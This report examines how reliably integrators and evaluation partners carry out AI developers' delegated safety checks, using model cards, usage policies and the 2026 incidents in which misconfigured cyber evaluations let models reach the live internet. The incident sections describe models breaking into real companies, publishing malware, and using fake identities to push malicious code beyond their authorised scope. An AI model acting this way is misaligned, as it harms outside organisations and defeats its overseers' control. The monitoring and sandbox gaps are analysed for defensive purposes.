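# How reliably third-party integrators carry out AI developers' safety checks

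## What a delegated safety check is and who handles it

A delegated safety check is one that an AI model's developer specifies and another organisation carries out, before or while it runs the model. Examples include testing a finished chatbot for harmful answers before launch and having a doctor read each piece of machine-written medical advice before the patient sees it. Other industries have long delegated checks. An aircraft manufacturer, for example, writes the inspection schedule, and mechanics at an airline or repair contractor carry out the inspections. AI developers have reason to delegate because they sell general-purpose models to companies that turn them into very different products, and many hazards appear only in the finished product.

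### The parties and what each can see

The *developer* builds the model and specifies how others must check it before use. The *integrator* is a separate organisation that builds the model into a working system or runs it in its own environment. The *deployer* puts the finished system to use, and may be the same organisation as the integrator. An *evaluation partner* is an outside organisation that tests the model in an environment the partner builds or runs. This role drew attention in 2026, when some AI evaluations were found to have internet access they should not have had. Statutes define these roles differently, which matters mostly for liability.

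Suppose an online furniture shop wants an assistant on its website that answers questions about deliveries and can issue small refunds. The shop hires a software firm, which pays an AI developer for access to a language model. The model runs on the developer's computers, and the firm's software sends it each customer's message and receives a reply. The firm writes the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation) and connects the model to the shop's order database and payment system.

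| Party | In the example | Can see | Can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The AI laboratory | Its own training and test records; messages passing through its service, as far as contracts and privacy rules allow | The model, its built-in safeguards, the firm's access |
| Integrator | The software firm | The system prompt, the connected tools, the application's logs | All of these, and any extra filters, but not the rented model |
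| Deployer | The furniture shop | Customers, complaints, refunds paid out | Where the assistant appears, what staff review, whether it launches |
| Evaluation partner | A testing organisation that works with the laboratory before the model's release | The model's behaviour in the partner's test environment | That environment, including its network connections |

Suppose a customer can persuade the assistant to refund the same sofa twice. The laboratory would struggle to find this fault because it has no copy of the shop's payment system to test. The software firm could find it in an afternoon, but it cannot retrain the model, so it would have to put a limit in the payment software. The shop would find the fault in its accounts after paying the second refund.

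*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes the same split in general terms for companies that modify someone else's model, for instance by training it further. These companies may lack the access or information they need to identify the risks of their own changes, while the original developer is unlikely to foresee every modification. The paper leaves out companies that use a model without modifying it, but the sofa problem arises for them as well.

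If the firm downloads an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone may copy, the developer can see little of how the firm uses it. No messages pass through the developer's service, and the developer cannot withdraw the firm's access. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, note that open-weight developers often have no practical way to monitor or correct what others do with their models.

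The AI labs' own documents use other words for these roles. Meta often uses "developers" for the companies that build on its models, which this report calls integrators. In Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, a "user" is anyone who submits input, from a person typing into the Claude app to a company building a product on the model.

### Checks, safeguards, rules and warnings

A delegated check fits neither of the two categories into which OpenAI (2026) divides its approach: policy-level restrictions on commercial users and model-level safeguards. OpenAI's statement appears in an Amnesty International document of June 2026.

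A delegated safety check requires someone outside the developer to examine something and reach a result that a third person could later ask to see. This distinguishes it from built-in safeguards, usage rules and warnings. The developer runs built-in safeguards itself. Anthropic, for example, has real-time controls that may block or limit certain outputs, and the integrator doesn't have to activate them. A usage rule forbids or limits a use. Mistral AI's *Usage Policy* bars customers from using the company's products to give professional advice without proper qualification, and a furniture shop complies by not offering such advice. A warning gives information and leaves the response to the reader.

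A model card, the document that describes a model's uses and limits, can contain both warnings and delegated checks. In the card for *Llama-4-Scout-17B-16E*, Meta warns that nobody can predict the model's outputs and that some may be inaccurate or objectionable. In the next sentence, Meta delegates a check by saying that developers should perform safety testing and tuning tailored to each application before deploying it.

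A developer can delegate a safety check through a rule worded as a prohibition. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) bans automating high-stakes actions without human review. A lender that uses the model to decide on loans can comply only by having a person review the decisions, so OpenAI has in effect delegated a check to the lender.

A safeguard may also come with a condition. According to Google Cloud's *Responsible AI*, its safety classifiers, the programs that screen text for harmful content, do not run when an input or output exceeds the model's length limit, so anyone relying on them also relies on the application to keep its texts short enough. Safety engineers call such a condition an assumption of use, because the supplier's safety argument depends on it and the integrator must make it true. Google Cloud is only warning integrators about the limit here. It would be delegating a check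 if it asked them to verify, before launch, that the application never exceeds the limit.

### Reliability in five steps

The reliability of a delegated check is the chance that the integrator does a required check correctly, in time, and acts on the result. For that to happen the integrator must

1. know that the check exists,
2. understand what it calls for,
3. perform it before the deadline,
4. perform it correctly, and
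5. act on what it finds.

The software firm in the example could fail at any step. Its engineers may never open the model card. They may take "safety testing" to mean checking that the website stays up under load. They may plan to test for misuse of the refund tool but run out of time before launch, or they may run the test against an old system prompt. Or they may find the double refund and report it, and the firm may launch anyway.

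As an illustration, with figures that are not measurements, let the success rates of the five steps be 0.98, 0.95, 0.95, 0.98 and 0.98, each conditional on success at the steps before it. The rate of 0.95 for understanding then means that 95 of every 100 integrators who know of the check also understand it. The overall reliability is the product:

0.98 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 0.85

Of 1,000 required checks, integrators are aware of 980, also understand 931, and carry out about 884 of those on time. They carry out about 867 both on time and correctly, and about 849 lead to the right action. Each step loses no more than about 5% of the checks that reach it, but together the steps lose about 15%. Perfecting one step would not help much. If integrators understood every check they were aware of, the overall success rate would rise only to 89%. To reach 99% with five equally reliable steps,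 each step would have to succeed about 99.8% of the time.

Because the rates are conditional, multiplying them does not assume that the steps are independent. The steps are probably related, since a firm too rushed to read the instructions properly is likely to rush the test as well. The rates for the later steps already account for this.

The figure also depends on what the developer counts. If it counts the test reports that integrators send in on time, it will get about 88% in this example, but some of those reports may cover tests that someone ran wrongly or whose results nobody used.

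Some checks happen once, before launch. Others recur, such as human review of every loan decision, and can be missed each time. Failures will vary between lenders, because one that has never heard of the review requirement misses every review, while one that knows and understands it may miss a few on busy days. An average completion rate of 0.85 across lenders could therefore include a small group that does no reviews at all.

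### Skipped checks and checks nobody assigned

An omission is a required step that did not happen, whatever the reason. A violation is a knowing departure from a required procedure, whether or not anyone intended harm. Some failures are both. Suppose the laboratory requires a test of refund requests before launch. If the firm's engineer never saw the requirement, the missing test is an omission but not a violation. If the project manager knew of the requirement and skipped the test to meet a Friday launch date, it is both. If the engineer tested last month's system prompt, knowing that the laboratory required a test of the current one, it is a violation but not an omission, because a test took place.

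Neither word fits when nobody asked for the test, because the firm has not departed from any requirement. The fault lies in how the parties divided the work. This is a latent condition, a weakness that goes unnoticed until other events expose it. Reminders and training may get an integrator to run a check it has been skipping, but they don't help when no document mentions the check. The reliability figure covers only required checks, so an integrator can score 100% and still launch a product that no one has tested.

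Real cases may fall between skipped and unassigned checks. Meta addresses its request for safety testing to "developers". In the furniture example, that could mean the software firm, which writes the code, or the shop, which decides to launch, and each may assume the other is doing the testing. Meta would then have assigned the check, but no one on the project would have taken it on. Whether the missing test counts as skipped or unassigned would depend on the contract between the firm and the shop.

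### What developers ask of integrators

The current documents contain two main requests: that integrators test the application before launch, and that they have people review consequential outputs while it runs. Which of these requests an integrator receives depends a good deal on whose model it uses.

Meta's April 2025 card for Llama 4 contains the fuller request for testing. Besides the safety testing already mentioned, Meta recommends that integrators build an evaluation dataset for their own use case, and it supplies filtering tools that they should deploy with the model. Meta tested image understanding with up to five images and asks anyone who uses more to do additional testing. It ran all its reported evaluations on the model in a 16-bit number format, although it also supplies compressed versions. The card has no separate request to test these versions, so an integrator who uses one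 has to infer that the general request covers it.

Google gives much the same advice to companies building on its Gemini models. Its *Safety guidance* recommends that they understand the application's risks, consider adjustments, perform safety testing suited to the use case, and gather feedback while monitoring use. It also recommends repeating the adjustments and testing until performance is "appropriate for your application", so integrators decide what level is good enough.

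Anthropic and OpenAI rely mainly on human review. Anthropic's current policy took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' archive record, *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. Its review requirement covers recommendations about individuals in eleven areas, including medicine, credit, housing and employment. A qualified person with the authority to change the recommendation must meaningfully review it before anyone delivers it as advice or acts on it. Some decisions wholly in the individual's favour, such as paying an insurance claim, are exempt. Where the model controls hardware that could injure someone, Anthropic requires a qualified person who can watch the equipment and stop it at any time. Limits on things like speed or force must come from the equipment itself or from a controller that does not depend on the model's output. OpenAI's policy, which took effect on 20 November 2026,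 requires human review of high-stakes actions in a similar range of areas. It also requires a licensed professional to be involved in tools that give tailored advice requiring a licence.

Neither usage policy includes a general request to test the finished application. The furniture shop's assistant makes no medical or credit decisions, and a small refund would hardly count as high-stakes. Under Anthropic's policy, the shop must tell customers that they are talking to an AI and is responsible for what the assistant does, but nobody is assigned the test that would find the double refund. If the firm had built the same assistant on Llama 4, Meta's card would have called for a test of the finished application.

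Some of the wording could even discourage a careful integrator from testing its own product. OpenAI's policy prohibits "unsolicited safety testing" without defining it, and Anthropic forbids attempts to bypass its guardrails without prior authorisation. Both rules are presumably aimed at attackers, but a firm that wants to find out whether customers can trick its assistant may reasonably wonder how much testing it is allowed to do.

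The model card for Mistral AI's *Mistral Medium 3.5 128B*, an open-weight model from April 2026, gives exact commands for checking the versions of two software libraries but doesn't request safety testing or safeguards. Mistral AI's *Mistral Medium 3.5* (2026), the model's documentation page, shows that the company deprecated it on 31 October in favour of Mistral Large 4, though the weights remain available for download. Mistral AI's *Additional Terms* require customers to report content promptly only once they identify it as breaking the usage policy. Sometimes a host provides the missing request for testing. On its page for another Mistral model, *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512*, NVIDIA tells integrators that they need additional testing with data from their own use case.

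It is unclear how common the Mistral pattern is. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Nearly all (99.6%) had a model card and 75.2% had safety-specific fields, but only 21.2% came with an acceptable use policy. The safety sections were often general disclaimers that did not describe test methods or observed failures. Chae and colleagues did not count how many cards ask an integrator to verify anything.

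Developers also change these requests. Anthropic's earlier *Usage Policy Update* limited the company's high-risk requirements to consumer-facing outputs. The current policy also covers uses such as screening job applicants, where the output goes to an employer. An integrator that knows only the earlier wording could unknowingly skip a required review.

OpenAI used to review applications itself, and its changelog shows that until October 2022 builders had to wait for its approval. In November 2022 it stopped requiring them to register their applications and relied on monitoring for policy violations instead. Today, services that give third parties direct access to OpenAI's models need its prior approval, but companies that build a model into their own product do not. Under OpenAI's and Anthropic's usage policies and Meta's card, integrators are not asked to report the results of reviews or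 tests, so these documents give the developers no way to learn how often their checks are carried out.

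## The 2026 AI evaluations that were wrongly connected to the internet

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during security tests. All three companies had used the same evaluation partner, Irregular. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were told they had no internet access, but Irregular's test environment had a live connection.

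The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a tester gives a model a fictional scenario and asks it to break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve hidden information, the flag. To learn how much a model could help an attacker, developers switch off safeguards that would block such work in the released product. The main protection for people outside the test is then the isolation of the test environment.

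### What happened, and who noticed

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company told its Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, and set no limits on where they could look for the flag. In four runs of one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target and found a real company whose website had the same name. It broke in, took credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In a run of another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published malware to a public software library, and 15 outside systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security firm, and the model used the firm's credentials to get further into the firm's systems.

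The third exercise involved an internal research model. The test environment shut down the model's target machine after 24 hours, which Anthropic later explained it had been configured to do. The model then looked elsewhere and broke into an unrelated company's application, but stopped when it recognised that the company was real.

OpenAI's case resembles the first of these. OpenAI (2026) reported that a fictional target's name matched a real domain, and that its model broke into the real website and operated it using credentials it had found. Irregular's audit was still under way but had found no effects beyond that site's own data.

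The dates below come from the companies' own accounts, except for Meta's, which comes from the press.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses a separate incident, with a different cause, in which its models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts searching its own test transcripts and halts its cyber evaluations |
| 24 July | Anthropic has identified all three incidents |
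| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and contacts the affected organisations, one of which it cannot yet reach |
| 29 July | Irregular notifies OpenAI |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its account |
| 4 August | OpenAI publishes its account |
| 5 August | Meta confirms an incident to the press |
| Mid-August | Irregular publishes its account |

Anthropic found the problem only because OpenAI's unrelated disclosure prompted it to look. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had known about the open connection. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed the intrusions, but the public software library's security systems removed the malicious package after about an hour. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April. In August Anthropic found a fourth, from January, in a set of transcripts that its first search had missed, so the fault had gone unnoticed for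 about six months.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Six of them, or about one in 23,500, were part of the three incidents. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* puts the frequency at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. OpenAI gave no count in its post.

These figures count only the runs in which a model used the connection against someone, not all the runs in which the connection was open. Irregular says that in the exercise with the shared name, the vast majority of runs stayed inside the simulation even though the internet was available. An evaluation partner could therefore have skipped the network check thousands of times without any incident revealing it.

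Much less is public about Meta's case. A spokesperson told CNN that a misconfiguration by Irregular had inadvertently given a Meta model internet access during an evaluation (quoted in Willison, 2026). Unnamed sources cited by Mann in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1, and one said it had changed another company's internal systems. Irregular told Reuters that this was the same environment issue Anthropic had disclosed, The News reported.

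Meta promised a "full retrospective" once it had all the facts, according to *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026). On 7 August, US senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive to ask, among other things, what exactly the misconfiguration was, which standards governed the isolation of the test environment, whether staff had followed them, and whether anyone at Meta had watched the evaluations live. Without answers to questions like these, it is hard to say which check Meta or Irregular missed.

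### Four checks that could have helped

Before a test starts, an engineer can try to reach the outside world by every network path open to the model and confirm that each attempt fails. Anthropic wrote that careful validation of this kind would have helped reveal the problem sooner, but did not say who should have done it. Irregular is the obvious candidate because it was Irregular's environment, though Anthropic wrote that measures were missing on both sides.

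A month later, Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It had needed other layers, including a process for verifying that a sandbox, or sealed-off computing environment, was sealed. So Anthropic had only assumed that the network was closed, but had presented this to Claude as fact. Irregular mentions no test of the connection in its account.

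Such a test would have had to be thorough. In the shared-name exercise, the model's environment was connected directly to the internet, so a single attempt to open an outside web page would probably have revealed the connection. But according to Anthropic, the research model reached the internet through its target machines, so an engineer who tested only the machine on which the model started could have recorded a pass.

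**Checking the fictional name.** Irregular was clearly responsible for this check. Its engineers chose the company name, and it says that it typically checks such names against existing companies and websites. Its initial review missed the match, and it notes that the real domain was not widely known. This suggests that the review searched for recognisable companies and did not look up the exact domain, which would have revealed the site however obscure it was. Irregular therefore did the check inadequately. Neither Irregular nor its customers mention any plan for the customers to check the name as well.

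A better search for matching names would have prevented only some of the harm. Only one of Anthropic's three incidents depended on a shared name, although it accounted for four of the six runs. Irregular also describes a model that reached a different site with a somewhat similar name, which an exact lookup would not have caught. A properly closed network would have stopped all of these breaches.

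Someone may register a domain name after engineers have checked that it is free and chosen it for a scenario. Irregular now wants a more systematic process for rechecking its scenarios before each run. None of the companies describes this as an existing duty, so the repeat name search was probably unassigned rather than skipped. Repeating the search might not have helped in this case, because Irregular's explanation implies that the real site already existed when its engineers first looked, and the same search would probably have missed it again.

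Anthropic lists real-time monitoring among the measures that could have exposed the problem, again without saying who should have done it. It monitored some high-risk evaluations, including in real time, but says it generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterward. It describes third-party evaluations as the biggest gap in its monitoring.

Sampling is a poor way to find six runs in 141,006. A random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six. To raise that chance to 95%, Anthropic would have had to sample about 39% of the transcripts, and the reviewer would still have had to recognise the problem.

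Irregular argues that live monitoring is harder than it sounds, because existing tools flag most of the hacking that a model is supposed to do in a hacking test. The incidents also tended to occur late, often hundreds of turns into a run. This explains well why a model's conduct is difficult to judge from a transcript, but it is a weaker explanation for missing the open connection. If a test is supposed to be offline, any traffic to a public address is a fault, whatever the model is doing, so the traffic alone could trigger an alarm. Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, told Osmonbekov she was taken aback that the developers had not been monitoring their models in real time.

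An alarm of that kind does depend on the person who sets it knowing that the test should be offline.

### What the developers and Irregular had agreed

It is not clear that everyone knew the test's intended design. Anthropic attributes the open connection to both a misconfiguration and a "misunderstanding" with its partner, Irregular. If the parties had agreed on an offline test and Irregular set it up wrongly, a check against the agreed design would have found the error. If they had different designs in mind, each could have checked its own work carefully and found nothing wrong.

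Irregular calls the access unintentional, but argues that controlled internet access is sometimes critical to a realistic test because real attackers use the internet. A developer that works with such a partner can't assume that every test is offline. Irregular traces the fault to a single evaluation scenario, but Anthropic describes three scenarios with the connection open.

Irregular says that evaluations typically have a turnaround of about 48 to 72 hours. In that time it runs at least thousands of simulations, usually on the model due for release and at least one other for comparison, and often with different settings for different experiments. This leaves little time for the two companies to go through the settings together, and each change of settings is another chance to leave a connection open. But the deadline alone does not explain why nobody properly looked up the domain or tested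 for a direct connection, because those checks take minutes.

Irregular now plans to work with its customers on a clearer process for documenting and agreeing on each test's set-up, assumptions and parameters. This should make misunderstandings less likely, because "no internet access" would become a written assumption of use that both sides had seen. Someone would still have to test whether it was true, since the written statement in Anthropic's prompt was false. Anthropic has since introduced new rules for its partners, including a request that they verify the isolation before every evaluation.

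Irregular cut off all internet access for the models it tests, a person familiar with the matter told Semafor. According to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Irregular did not plan to restore access until it had a new process for containing models. OpenAI said it would review how it agrees on scope, isolation, monitoring and stop conditions with outside testers. OpenAI kept working with Irregular, whose *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a later evaluation of an OpenAI model.

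The contracts between Irregular and the three developers are not public, which limits what outsiders can conclude about blame. If a contract required Irregular to confirm that the network was closed and it did not, Irregular skipped a required check. If no contract or instruction assigned the test to anyone, the weakness lay in how the companies had divided the work.

Even a well-drafted contract may not cover a faulty test environment. SC Media's commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that these contracts are written around a particular engagement, listing its targets, excluded systems and stop conditions. Those terms assume that the environment behaves as both parties expect. The commentary proposes that customers should have a right to find out later whether their tests ran on a faulty configuration. That right would have been useful to OpenAI in July 2026,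 when it learned of its own incident two days after Anthropic had alerted Irregular.

### Two errors at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government evaluator, had trouble in the same weeks with an internet connection it had opened on purpose. AISI tests the capabilities of leading AI models, often with the developers' safeguards switched off. Its *Incident Report* covers a single hacking challenge that AISI ran 122 times in late July, using seven models and two simulated networks. AISI had given the models internet access so that they could download tools and work in conditions closer to a human attacker's.

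In 10 of the 122 runs, a model took actions on the live internet that AISI had not authorized. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence that real-world harm resulted.

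Path validation would have exposed Irregular's fault, but it would not have helped here because AISI intended the connection to be open. According to OpenAI, AISI had told the models which simulated networks they could attack and had named several systems as out of scope, but had not explicitly told them how they could and could not use the internet. AISI says that earlier models had not clearly needed such instructions. It had also judged the risk of internet access acceptable for those models, and it admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced.

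In some runs, an error in the prompt also contributed by making the task appear impossible to solve without going beyond its scope. But models went beyond the scope even in runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the error does not fully explain their behaviour.

A later AISI experiment gives some idea of how much the wording matters. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that GPT-6 Astra attacked simulated software projects outside its assignment in 60 of 499 samples when researchers did not address whether it could use the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they explicitly prohibited internet access. But a total ban is easier to state and follow than a partial permission, so the experiment does not show how well a list of permitted uses would have worked in July.

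AISI's responsibility is easier to trace than Irregular's or Anthropic's. It designed the evaluation, ran the network and decided to allow internet access, so the problem did not depend on a handoff between organisations. AISI also caught the problem much sooner. Its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the unsanctioned behaviour began, and stopped all the runs within about an hour. The alert came from general security monitoring, as AISI had no system designed to monitor the evaluation while it ran.

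On 1 December AISI reported a set-up error in a different test, its Zero Energy range, which simulates the network of a company with strong defences. A misconfigured router inside the simulation let the models reach protected internal services from their starting machine, when they should first have had to compromise the network's outer machines. *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* (Mathur) states that the internet was off throughout the test.

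This error put no outside organisation at risk, but it affected what the test measured. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra started from a better position than AISI had intended, though still without login credentials, and broke into the network in every completed run.

The December case is a warning against treating network validation as a quick check. AISI built Zero Energy over five months with the security company SpecterOps, and its own review missed the router error, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had also helped to review the security architecture. If specialists with months to work can overlook a network path, a partner with two or three days can too. Confirming that nothing leaves the environment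 is much easier than confirming that every route within it matches the design, and only the first check was needed to protect the companies that the models attacked in Irregular's tests.

### From evaluation partners to commercial integrators

Commercial integrators can repeat the central mistake in these incidents, which was to give a model a false description of the system around it. Suppose the software firm in the furniture example tells the shop's assistant that it is working with a test copy of the payment system, but an engineer has connected the live one. The assistant might then issue refunds freely to test the tool. The AI laboratory can at most read the firm's description, which can't confirm which payment system is connected, so someone at the firm has to check.

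One error can also affect many customers, as it did when three developers relied on Irregular's environment. A software firm that sells the same assistant to 30 shops could give them all the same faulty connection. Thirty clean reports from that firm would be weak evidence if they all depended on one engineer's untested belief.

The frequency of the breaches, on the other hand, is weak evidence about ordinary products. In Irregular's tests, models were asked to attack, were rewarded for persistence and ran without the usual safeguards. Anthropic says that the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked the behaviour. An AI shop assistant has a much milder task and normally keeps its safeguards. But safeguards against hacking would not necessarily stop it from paying a refund twice, because refunds are legitimate in other circumstances.

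Mistaken internet connections could be harder to detect in commercial use. Anthropic had the transcripts of its evaluations and could search 141,006 of them within days. Developers usually see much less of what commercial integrators do, so a mistake might be discovered only through a customer's complaint or a gap in the accounts.

The Irregular incidents can't establish that ordinary integrators miss these checks more often than a specialist security company does. The incidents concern one partner, and nobody has published how many checks the developers required of it or how many it completed, so there is no completion rate to compare with anyone else's. Ordinary integrators may well miss more checks, since most have less security expertise and a product to launch.

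The new rules that followed also cover evaluation partners better than integrators. Anthropic's requirements for partners do not apply to customers who use its safeguarded models. On 16 October three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for preparing for and handling incidents in which AI agents exceed their instructions. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents on long tasks with little supervision, though deployers can use them too. One practice is to design controls on the assumption that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations.

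## Deciding which checks the developer should keep

A developer that expects its partners to misconfigure safety checks has good reason to delegate fewer of them. Safety engineers have long followed a rule that has the same effect. They try to remove a hazard by design, add protective measures against whatever remains, and rely on instructions only for the risks those measures don't cover.

### Design first, instructions last

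ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, turns this rule into an order of priority. The manufacturer must first consider inherently safe design and manufacture, then protective measures in the device or the manufacturing process, and finally information for safety, with training where appropriate. For example, if a pump that delivers a drug into a patient's vein could run too fast, the manufacturer could give it a reservoir too small to hold a dangerous dose, add a sensor that stops the pump above a set rate, or print a line in the manual telling nurses to check the rate every hour.

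Article 9 of the EU's AI Act follows much the same sequence for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The provider must eliminate or reduce risks through design and development as far as technically feasible, and control the risks it cannot eliminate. It must also give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The Act requires this information in any case, so providing it can't replace the other measures. The provider of such a system is often the integrator, not the company that trained the model.

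Instructions come last because they depend on the most things going right. The small reservoir protects the patient even if nobody thinks about it. The sensor can break, but it doesn't depend on anyone's memory. The line in the manual helps only if a nurse reads it, remembers it and has time to act on it.

A check that the developer delegates has to get through all five steps, and in the earlier illustration 15% of checks did not.

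An integrator may respond to an instruction with a safeguard much stronger than the instruction itself. If the laboratory's request for a refund test leads the software firm to put a limit in the payment system, the shop has protection by design. But the laboratory can't count on this, because another firm may read the same request and do nothing. Meta's filtering tools for Llama 4 have a similar weakness. They provide protection once an integrator installs them, but Meta relies only on the model card to get integrators to do so.

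The order of preference applies only to the options that exist, and the laboratory can't design out the double refund, because a model that never approves refunds is useless to a shop that wants an assistant to approve them. The laboratory also doesn't know which refunds the shop considers small, or whether the payment system already catches duplicates. Delegating a check is the right choice when the hazard comes from a setting that only the integrator knows, provided the integrator is capable of doing the check. Article 9 requires providers to consider the knowledge, experience and training they can expect of a deployer.

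ISO 14971 also requires manufacturers to verify that each control is in place and works, and to look for new risks that the control creates. A developer that keeps a control in-house takes on this work too.

### The case for keeping control with the developer

A developer has to build a central control only once. Suppose a thousand integrators each have to install a filter, and 85% of them do it properly. That leaves 150 products without one. If the developer runs the filter on its own servers, all thousand products have it. (If the developer's filter is broken, none of them do.)

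The developer can also see activity across its customers. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a method that Anthropic uses to monitor Claude. After each reply, a short added instruction has the model assess whether the conversation involves a harmful request, what kind of harm, and how urgently a person should review it. On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they leave out any harm that both missed. But since June the method has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified.

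An integrator could add a similar instruction to its own product, but it would still see only its own customers, and a campaign spread thinly over many products may look harmless in each of them. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas ranging from cyber operations to scams and fraud. Anthropic used what it learned from them to strengthen its safeguards, which could benefit even integrators that had never encountered the attackers, with no work on their part.

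Differences in skill and money are also reasons for the developer to keep checks. Williams and colleagues note that foundation model developers are generally well resourced, whereas those who modify the models range from individuals to large corporations, and regulation can disproportionately burden the smaller ones. They expect that reducing the risks from modification will require rules on the original developers, such as requirements to build in safeguards or limit what others can change.

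The best objection to central control is that it treats very different customers alike. Anthropic had this trouble with the classifier that blocks dangerous biology questions on Fable 5. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company consulted experts, rewrote its definitions of blocked and allowed content, and retrained the classifier, which now triggers for many fewer harmless requests than it did at the model's launch. Because the control was central, both the fault and its correction applied to every customer at once. Williams and colleagues similarly warn that rules aimed only at the original developers could make those developers overly restrictive. Such rules might also leave a regulator unable to step in directly when the developer's measures fail.

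### The case for leaving control to the integrator

The safety of a finished application depends on more than the model. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which small changes to the system prompt made models less safe, and so did adding a component that retrieves documents for the model to use. A developer can test its model thoroughly and still miss these effects.

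Goh and colleagues, most of whom work at Singapore's government technology agency, tested two chatbots intended for the public. They worked from the outside, as ordinary users would, sending prompts and judging the replies. They wrote 1,600 basic prompts designed to draw out unsafe answers, then used attack templates to produce 21 harder versions of each, 33,600 in all. The two chatbots responded notably differently, which the researchers put down to their configuration and context. The tests revealed problems in time for the development teams to deal with them before release.

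Only someone who knows the application can say what counts as a bad answer. In the paper's example, the owner of a refund chatbot does not want it to respond to messages about self-harm at all. A general-purpose safety classifier could pass a kind and sensible reply because nothing in it is unsafe, but the owner would count that reply as a failure. There is also no general pass mark, so each organisation has to decide what is safe enough for its own use.

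With open-weight models, the integrator may be the only party left with any control. In an example from Williams and colleagues, a developer trains its model to refuse requests for help acquiring chemical weapons, but a downstream company could override that training. They add that modification may be riskier once a developer has released the weights.

Downstream control is therefore necessary for open weights, but it is not dependable, because anyone who wants to remove the safeguards is unlikely to carry out the safety test. For the most severe hazards, the developer has to do its own check before release, while it can still decide not to publish the weights. Williams and colleagues suggest that policymakers be ready to add targeted duties for downstream companies that can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

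Application testing also gives developers an excuse to do less. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may shift the burden of evaluation away from frontier model developers, and insist that it should complement those developers' own tests. The Singapore agency also had enough staff to write thousands of test prompts, and a small software firm may not.

The agency then began building one shared platform for safety tests and another for guardrails, so that each product team would not have to set up its own. A central group keeps the tests up to date, and the teams apply them to their own applications. An AI developer could adopt a similar compromise, supplying the test prompts and scoring tools while each integrator runs them against its real system prompt and tools. The developer would do the difficult part only once, but it would still depend on integrators to run the tests.

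### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Volvo played the role of the developer, and Uber was both integrator and deployer. Volvo had built the car with a forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), both worked when a person drove the car but switched off whenever Uber's system took over.

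Volvo knew about this and had enabled Uber to design the test car this way. Both companies regarded the two systems as incompatible. The systems' radars operated on the same frequencies and were likely to misread signals. The brake unit also had no way to prioritize one system's braking command over the other's if both sent one.

Uber's own system was in some respects worse at avoiding collisions than the one it replaced. It detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her movement, so it could not predict her path. It identified an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Because Uber was concerned about false alarms, it had programmed the system to wait one second before braking in an emergency, and then to brake hard only if this could still prevent a crash.

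That left the operator in the driver's seat, who was looking down towards her phone. Uber had in effect removed a protective measure and relied on an instruction to watch the road. It had reason to know that instruction was weak, because it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018 and had cut the number of operators per car from two to one in autumn 2017.

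Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system switched on, using 20 variations of the woman's movement. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, whereas the real car was travelling at 39 mph just before impact. However, Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The car was also going slightly faster than 43 mph, the system's limit for handling pedestrians, when the braking would have begun. Thatcham Research, a British organisation, re-enacted the crash on a closed course, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly.

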